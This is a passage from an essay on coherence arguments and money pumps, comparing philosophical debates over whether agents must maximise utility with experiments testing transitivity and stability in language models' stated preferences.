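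Yudkowsky also describes a pump for people who violate independence, as Savage did at first. Such people might prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they get to play or get nothing, and a switch determines whether they play for the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, they face the 50% and 45% chances, so they pay a penny to set the switch to $5 million. If the coin lets them play, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to set the switch back, which leaves them two cents worse off than if they had left it alone.

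An agent can't check every possible combination of choices for such losses. But Yudkowsky argues that if a machine reasons much better than we do, we won't be able to see the losses that remain, so it will look to us like an agent that maximises a utility function.

### Whether any behaviour counts as coherent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this prediction rules out almost nothing. His argument relies on the same construction that Armstrong and Mindermann used for the renter's cycle, which assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This construction works even for a robot that only twitches and for a program that always picks the action whose name begins with "A".

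The construction also makes the choices of the renter in the money pump consistent, since the renter may like moving from C to B to A and back. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has gone in a circle, but the airline hasn't exploited them. We can call the renter's swaps wasteful only if we assume that the renter cares about which flat they end up in and not about the moves. Shah points out that the theorem gives us no reason to assume this about an AI system, or even that it has preferences.

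Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits its internal preferences. In one example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 a week by accepting evening-only access. The user now pays $6 for less than they could have had for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the program contains preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it still has a reason to change.

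Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the car, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to move once the couple agrees.

This is a good answer if agents have preferences that exist apart from their behaviour, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks preferences exist only in an observer's model. So we can't use the coherence arguments to establish whether an agent has preferences in the first place. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Grace accepts Shah's point that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour, but expects pressure towards coherence to make some behaviour more likely.

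Others defend the prediction by pointing to training. If developers score an AI system on the results it achieves, training will weed out preferences that lead it in circles, because these waste time and money. This is probably true of many systems, but the argument now depends on what developers choose to score. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) gives the example of a trading program that copies what a pure profit-seeker would do whenever that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This program also maximises a utility function, one that covers its actions as well as its profits. The post concedes that developers may find it easier to train systems on results alone, since a trader's profits come in every day and a court case over whether a trade was legal takes much longer.

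### Gaps that leave nothing to exploit

Another objection, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), is that no theorem cited for the argument shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms to a utility function and does not concern losing resources. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs about probabilities, not its preferences.

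One commenter called Thornley's title plainly wrong and wanted a stronger case against completeness. Part of this dispute is about the word "theorem". Yudkowsky admits that the examples about Robert and the switch are only intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the actual theorem. It does concern dominated strategies, but Thornley seems to be right that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't give an agent a reason to acquire them.

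Completeness matters most because an agent can violate it without having cyclic preferences. Suppose a renter has a gap between flats A and B, meaning that they prefer neither, and a $10 difference in monthly rent wouldn't change that. They have A and swap it for B because they see no reason not to. For the same reason, they then swap B for A at a rent $10 higher. They now pay more for the flat they started with. But their preferences didn't require either swap, so they could have refused both.

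Thornley proposes a rule for agents with gaps: an agent that has turned down an option never takes anything it likes less than that option. The rule stops the renter from going back to A at the higher rent. It also never makes an agent go against its preferences, provided they are transitive and the agent can look ahead. Suppose the agent gave up X and must now choose between Y and Z. If it likes Y less than X, the rule requires it to take Z. That would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also like Z less than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up X to choose between two worse things.

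The proof doesn't extend to the renter with the cycle. That renter might give up A for a choice between B and C, because they prefer C to A. The rule then forbids B, which they like less than A, so they have to take C even though they prefer B. Agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid this by being careful about the order of their choices, but agents with cycles sometimes have to override a preference.

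Wentworth had already argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that an agent with gaps in its preferences can behave like a committee whose members must all agree to any change. Each change the committee accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of accepted changes can leave it worse off than when it started. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argued that the members would often gain by making a deal in advance.

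To see why, suppose the committee has two members, one who cares about the commute and one who cares about light. Tomorrow it will get one of two offers, with equal chances. The first would improve the commute by 5 and make the light worse by 1. The second would improve the light by 5 and make the commute worse by 1. If each member has a veto, the committee would refuse either offer and nobody would gain. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each member can expect an average gain of ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2.

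So an agent with gaps in its preferences may miss out on gains even if nobody can exploit it, and committee members who can make binding deals have a reason to close the gaps. After the deal, the committee acts as if it had a rate for trading commute against light. The members had no such rate before the deal, and the deal doesn't require a particular one, because the committee would accept both offers at any rate that makes a unit of light worth between one fifth and five units of commute.

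In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales also thinks that the argument from exploitation to utility maximisation fails. He recommends using several kinds of model for advanced AI, and sometimes asking what goals a system is likely to develop instead of which formula describes its decisions. How often an agent would meet an exploiter also matters. The renter loses 3 only if somebody knows about the cycle and can offer the right swaps in the right order. If that almost never happens, repairing the cycle could take more effort than it is worth. Grace observes that such pressures haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although machines may be easier to reform.

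### Three repairs and three different flats

Suppose the pressure does work, and the renter decides to remove the cycle. Reversing any one of the three preferences is enough. If they learn from the money pump by refusing the swap that would return them to their first flat, the preference they reverse will depend on which flat that was.

| Starting flat | Swap they learn to refuse | Preference they reverse | New ranking |
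|---|---|---|---|
| C | A for C | C over A | A, B, C |
| A | B for A | A over B | B, C, A |
| B | C for B | B over C | C, A, B |

All three renters started with the same preferences and learned the same lesson, but each now has a different favourite. None of them can be exploited by this money pump again. Which flat each renter started in could have depended only on which lease was available that year, so their new ranking is poor evidence of what they valued before. Yudkowsky accepts that the argument doesn't determine which ranking to adopt. In an example with three pizza toppings, he counts at least six consistent orderings, any of which would stop the waste.

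Perhaps we could do better by looking for the ranking that changes the renter's preferences least, which is also how Beck defines purified preferences. niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* turns this idea into a procedure, and *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (2024), also by niplav, develops it. The procedure represents each option as a dot, with an arrow from X to Y if the agent prefers X to Y. It then finds the complete, transitive ranking that takes the fewest edits to reach. Each edit adds or removes one arrow, so reversing a preference takes two.

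The renter's cycle is two edits away from each of the rankings in the table, and four edits away from the other three possible rankings (A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A). The method therefore rules out half of the rankings but leaves a three-way tie. Each of the renter's preferences appears in two of the tied rankings and is reversed in the third, so the three don't all agree about any pair of flats. A renter who preferred A to B but had no view about C would also have three closest rankings, but all three would put A above B.

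niplav calls the number of tied rankings the "confusion" of a set of preferences. Of all the possible diagrams with three options, 28% have a single closest ranking. The figure falls to 16% with four options and 10% with five. These diagrams include many strange ones that no real agent is likely to have, so the figures don't tell us how often people's preferences have a unique repair. But they do give us little reason to hope that ties will disappear as we learn about more options. The closest repair can also do damage. With four options, there are already cases in which it preserves none of the largest parts of the agent's preferences that were consistent to begin with.

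The strength of each preference could break the tie. niplav also considers a method called HodgeRank, which gives each option a score so that the differences between scores fit the strengths of the preferences as closely as possible. Suppose the renter would pay up to 30 to have A instead of B, 24 to have B instead of C, and 9 to have C instead of A. When the agent has compared every pair, we can find an option's score by adding up its margins over the others, counting losses as negative, and dividing by the number of options:

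A: (30 − 9)/3 = 7

B: (24 − 30)/3 = −2

C: (9 − 24)/3 = −5

The ranking is A, B, C. The renter would pay 30 to swap B for A, 24 to swap C for B, and 9 to swap A for C. The corresponding differences in score are 9, 3 and −12. Subtracting them leaves 21 in each comparison, or 63 in total. A seller who charged the full amount for every swap could take exactly 63 from the renter in one round of swaps. In effect, HodgeRank removes the part of the preferences that a money pump can exploit and keeps the rest.

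HodgeRank gives a single answer, but it assumes that the error is spread evenly over the three comparisons. In the example of the marble hall, only the comparison between C and A was wrong. The renter preferred each flat in the cycle to the next by 1, so HodgeRank gives all three a score of 0 and treats the renter as indifferent, although A was the best. It gives the same scores in the version where a dark flat caused the cycle and B was the best. To find the better repair, we would need to know what caused the cycle, and we can't learn that from the size of the change.

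### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

Grace raises a more basic doubt about whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. Grace's example is an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. It will buy an apple for $2 and then sell it for $1. We would say that it has lost a dollar, but the agent considered both trades fair, so by its own standards it is no worse off. Enough trades like these could leave it with any amount of money, and it would never mind. It could approve of a change that made it more coherent, or equally of one that made it less coherent.

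The same question arises for the renter. Criticising the three swaps because they cost 3 relies on the renter's preference for having more money. But the renter also had three preferences about flats, each strong enough to justify the price of a swap. It isn't obvious why the preference for money should take priority.

The best answer is probably that the renter can compare the beginning of the lap with the end. They have the same flat at both points but less money at the end, so their preferences between flats don't affect the comparison. This gives them a good reason not to pay for another lap, but no reason to drop their preference for C over A rather than their preference for A over B. They don't have to drop either, because they could keep all three preferences and stop accepting swaps.

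Grace guesses that agents which reform will mostly end up close to where they began, but less conflicted. For example, an agent that is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15 might settle on a rate of 12. That seems likely enough, but a rate of 11 or 14 would have stopped the waste just as well. Someone who met this agent only after the change would see it always trade at 12, and might easily conclude that a red ball had been worth 12 blue ones to it from the start.

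## What the choices of language models show

Nobody can rerun a person's life to see whether they would end up with different preferences, but researchers can come closer to this with a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train such a model further to answer questions. It assigns a probability to each possible answer and draws one at random according to those probabilities. It can answer the same question a thousand times without remembering its earlier answers. When researchers say that a model prefers A to B, they mostly mean that it picks A more often, which leaves open what, if anything, explains the pattern.

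### A utility function from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, requiring a one-letter answer. They asked each model most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the descriptions.

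They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and noise with a standard deviation σ. The chance of picking *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>)/√(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If flats A, B and C had averages of 3, 2 and 1 and each had a standard deviation of 1, a model would pick A over B 76% of the time and A over C 92% of the time.

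Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The trend fits the prediction that capable agents become coherent, although nobody in the experiment was exploiting the models' cycles.

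A rate of 1% is far below the 25% of these sets that would have cycles if a model tossed a coin for every answer, but even a crude ranking would produce few cycles, because the outcomes differ enormously in how good they are. Suppose a model could only sort outcomes into six equal groups, from terrible to wonderful, and tossed a coin whenever two outcomes came from the same group. A cycle could then occur only if all three outcomes came from one group, so the chance would be 1/36 × ¼, or about 0.7%. A fitted utility function would still predict about 92% of this model's choices. Similarly, the renter would look just as coherent if most of their choices were between a flat and a damp basement.

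The fitted utilities also implied trade-offs that nobody had asked about directly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this preference if asked outright. If a person answered this inconsistently, we would call it a failure of procedure invariance, and it would be unclear which answer to believe.

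### Choosing whichever option comes first

Models sometimes pick the same letter whichever option it stands for. GPT-4o answered "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and "A" again when the two swapped places. But it consistently picked the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking A. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50% preference for each option, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices considerably better.

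Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat position differently. They had 20 models choose between tasks and begin the ones they picked. One set of tasks consisted of questions from Quora and others the researchers had generated, and the other set consisted of professional work from 44 occupations. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle frequency for the questions.

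Some of this trend comes from the order in which the options were shown. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the task listed first by odds of 257 to 1. If the order is random and a model always picks the first option, its choices are effectively coin tosses, and a quarter of its sets of three options will form cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

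Wang and colleagues still prefer the figures that include every model, because intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on a model's answers. But if a renter always took the flat on the left-hand page of a brochure, we would learn nothing about whether their values conflict. The cycles would disappear if we averaged over both page orders, and we would probably conclude that the renter had no preference among those flats or hadn't considered them. Mazeika and colleagues' car example suggests that GPT-4o did take the options into account, at least when the difference between them was large.

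Models that reason in writing before they answer were less biased towards one position. Given two equally attractive questions, a model with the average bias of this group would pick the one in its favoured position about 63% of the time, compared with 79% for models that answer at once.

### Making one option better

Another test of coherence is whether a model favours an option more when the option improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each. Each of 16 model configurations then chose between all seven versions and 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. For each outcome and fixed statement, they checked whether the model picked each version at least as often as the next worse one.

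On average, only 59.5% of these sequences never dipped. The models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome about 97% of the time, so a dip often means something like the renter's cycle, in which a renter prefers flat A to flat B, and A with a balcony to A without one, but chooses B over A with a balcony.

| Model | Sequences without a dip, answering at once | Sequences without a dip, reasoning first |
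|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the score at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. The middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning, so the score did not rise consistently with size. But reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it.

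The score has two weaknesses. First, it counts a sequence that never moves as a success. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its sequences showed a reliable trend, the lowest share in the study. Some flat sequences are sensible, since no improvement to a household's finances would outweigh an asteroid impact, but they don't show that the model responds to improvements. Second, the score counts a small dip as a failure. A version of GLM-4.5 without the later training had the worst score, 10.1%, although 87% of its sequences showed a reliable trend. Ajayi and colleagues read its probabilities directly, so a drop of a fraction of a percentage point was enough for a sequence to fail.

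Some of the reversals that Ajayi and colleagues report are probably near-ties. They point out that models answered decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, and still reversed themselves one step later. But they had set temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so each model gave its likeliest answer every time. At that setting, a model that gives one option a 51% chance and the other 49% will look completely decided, and a tiny change in wording can reverse all its answers.

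They suspect that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, because scores were lowest for personal freedom and religion and highest for life and species. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited, since only one of the 100 outcomes was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

### One noisy ranking or several rankings

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten Llama models the gambles that Tversky used on people, along with similar ones. They tested whether the answers satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and whether a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced them. Only 11 of 600 tests showed substantial violations, all in models that developers had trained further to chat or follow instructions. Six of the 11 occurred when the question gave the odds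 as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize. The models without that further training passed every time, but this doesn't show that they had preferences, because someone who tossed a coin for every answer would also pass both tests. When one of these models was allowed to keep writing, it chose the first gamble, then the second, then neither.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

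if P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) is at least as large as both P(AB) and P(BC).

Under the strong condition, an adviser should pick the best flat over the worst at least as reliably as over the middle one. Bob's adviser picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 70% of the time, which satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels. They then simulated answers from a single ranking with random noise to estimate how large the violations would be by chance. The real violations were larger in nearly every case, and they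 remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

The departures varied greatly in size. With wording and order fixed, the average shortfall in P(AC) exceeded the simulated one by about 9 percentage points for one model's moral choices, but by only 0.02 points for another model's comparisons of cities. With many thousands of answers, even a tiny departure can be statistically significant.

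Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the answers, and they include Mazeika and colleagues' model in this. That goes a little too far. Their argument assumes that every option has the same noise, whereas Mazeika and colleagues allow each outcome its own standard deviation. Here are the flats again, with averages of 3, 2 and 1:

| Standard deviations of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
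|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| ½, ½, 3 | 92% | 63% | 74% |

The second row violates strong stochastic transitivity, although A always has the highest average and C the lowest. A vague description of flat C could cause this. But unequal noise can't explain majority choices that form a cycle, because the option with the higher average wins at least half the time. One model's choices formed such a cycle. It mostly chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

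Chawla and colleagues' explanation is that a model contains several transitive rankings and uses one of them for each answer, like the renter who considers only commute, light or quiet at any one time. They fitted up to five rankings per model and task, and allowed for some random answers. In most cases this mixture predicted held-back comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for the moral choices and the half-lives. They call the set of rankings a "parliament of thoughts" and attribute it to the millions of people with incompatible values who wrote the training text.

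This is the view that values conflict, applied to a machine. It has more support than the subagents we could invent for the renter, because the rankings had to predict new comparisons. But Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist. Noise that affects related options together could produce a similar pattern.

A different approach attributes one set of values to the model and treats departures from it as errors. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines answers from 15 economic tests to estimate a model's social and environmental preferences. It assumes that the model is more likely to choose better options but occasionally picks at random. This is much like preference purification and has the same difficulty, because the estimates are right only if the errors have the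 assumed form. A model with several preference rankings would violate that assumption.

### Questions with a right answer

Two of Chawla and colleagues' tasks have nothing to do with values. Cities have a definite order by population, so if a model's answers about populations can't come from one ranking, the fault must lie in the model's judgements. Oprea's mirrors served the same purpose for people, but it was unclear whether the participants had understood them.

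For four of the seven models, fitting the answers about cities took at least two rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about Denver, the country's 19th largest city, were especially inconsistent. Two of the model's fitted rankings, which together accounted for 41% of its answers, put Denver third, while its main ranking put Denver 41st. Nearly 14% of the sets of three cities that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of under 6%.

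Chawla and colleagues interpret the need for several rankings as a sign of conflicting values in the moral task and of confusion in the factual ones. They may be right, but the method gives the same kind of result for both, so the number of rankings alone doesn't show which kind of task the answers came from. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of about five rankings for city populations and only about two and a half for the moral choices, so the number can't measure how much a model's values conflict.

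This supports Wentworth and Lorell's side of the dispute about people. Answers about something orderly can still be systematically inconsistent, and several consistent rankings can tie for the best fit to them. The renter's cycle could therefore come from misjudging orderly values, but this doesn't show that the renter has such values. We know that the populations have an order because the Census Bureau has counted people, but nobody has a comparable record of which joke is funniest or how much the renter values light.

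Consistency isn't good evidence of knowledge either. For each of three models, a single ranking was enough to describe its answers about half-lives, the harder factual task. Chawla and colleagues suspect that models with no relevant knowledge default to a single uninformative ranking, while those with partial knowledge give inconsistent answers. The valuations of the business students in *Coherent Arbitrariness* were similarly orderly, although they were anchored to a price taken from each student's social security number.

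### Whether the ranking carries over to other behaviour

The friend with the lease might describe the renter to a language model and ask how much the renter would pay for each flat. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested six models on questions like this about flats, hotels and flights in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026). They asked for the most that the person described would pay for one item and, separately, how much the price of one offer would have to change for that person to be indifferent between it and another.

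Suppose a model estimates that the renter would pay up to $1,300 for flat A, which rents for $1,100, and up to $1,200 for flat B, which rents for $1,050. The renter would then gain $200 from A and $150 from B, so B's rent would have to fall by $50 to make them equally attractive. If the model answers $120 when asked directly how far B's rent would have to fall, no single set of values fits all its answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, which averaging over repeated answers did not remove. The answers disagreed most between the two types of question, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students contradicted themselves between choosing and pricing. But the models were estimating someone else's values, so we can learn little about the renter from their inconsistency, just as we could learn little from two bad guesses by the friend.

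Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

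| Difference between the two prompts | Comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from 50%. The other figures show that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The results for harmful outcomes also show that models don't always ignore what a prize will pay for, although the researchers chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

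We expect a person's strong preference to show up in more than one kind of behaviour. If a renter always picks flat A on a questionnaire but won't cross the road to view it, we have reason to doubt the questionnaire. The models may have had a more ordinary reason not to try harder, since they had little cause to believe in the sponsor, and plenty of people would like a charity to win some money but wouldn't write a better essay for its sake. Still, the result limits what we can infer from a well-fitted utility function. It is consistent with the view that such a function is an observer's summary of behaviour, and here the summary holds for forced choices but not for essays.

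The rankings do carry over in some other cases. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues let models write about any topic, then had another model compose questions that would call for similar essays. Nearly every model preferred those questions to ones that people had asked. The models' free writing thus predicted their later choices, which is some evidence of a stable disposition, though perhaps only one to produce familiar text.

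Small changes of wording can't fully explain these preferences, although critics could say that they are all just effects of the prompt. Ajayi and colleagues come close to that view when they suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response to its framing. But when Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors and changed the labels, GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same. Preferences change more when a model is asked for a different kind of response, such as a price or an essay instead of a choice.

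### Looking inside a model

Researchers can record all the activity inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. Mazeika and colleagues gave models one outcome at a time, recorded the internal activity, and trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict the outcome's utility from that activity. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to the choices themselves. So the activity in these models contains information about an outcome's utility even when there is no alternative to compare it with, as we would expect if the models choose by comparing fixed values.

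The probe can't show that the model uses this information to choose. Padoa-Schioppa made the same point about value signals in the brain, and neuroscientists responded by stimulating the neurons. Researchers could similarly change the model's internal activity and see whether its choices change as the probe predicts. A probe that reads one outcome at a time also has to give each outcome a single number, so it can't represent a cycle. It would miss a model's equivalent of the $50 rule, which depends on both options.

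### Where models differ from people

A person who gives two different answers to the same question may have slipped or changed their mind. If a model starts afresh with each question, its preferences can't change between questions, so researchers don't need Birnbaum's assumption that preferences stay fixed during a session. But the experimenter partly controls how random the model's answers are. Suppose a model, like the renter with three moods, picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability ⅔ each. If it answers with a single letter at a temperature of zero, it will always give the likelier answer and so repeat the full cycle. Steady cycles are the best evidence that some people have cyclic preferences, but in a model they could just reflect the temperature setting.

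A model's choices may also resemble those of a group more than those of one person. Chawla and colleagues compared their models with human answers to the same moral dilemmas, and fitted three rankings to the human answers too. The main ranking, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives. But these answers came from many people, each of whom could have had one consistent ranking, so they don't show that any individual is divided in the way the models seem to be.

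A model that chooses flat A will never live there. We could check the renter's choice against how content they are after a year, and Wentworth and Lorell would count that feeling as evidence about the renter's values. We have no obvious equivalent for a model that prefers to receive a kayak. Wang and colleagues came nearest by making models do the tasks they picked, but they measured what the models chose and did not separately measure whether a choice turned out well for the model.

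Models are better subjects than people in one respect, because researchers can restart the same model with different text before the question. Mazeika and colleagues inserted long extracts from programming work before their questions, and the models' utilities hardly changed. But programming work gives a model little reason to change unrelated preferences, so an arbitrary price would be a harder test. Researchers could ask a model whether the renter's flat C is worth $900 a month, restart it from the same state and ask about $1,500 instead, then see whether the prices it later gives for A and B depend on which figure it was shown.
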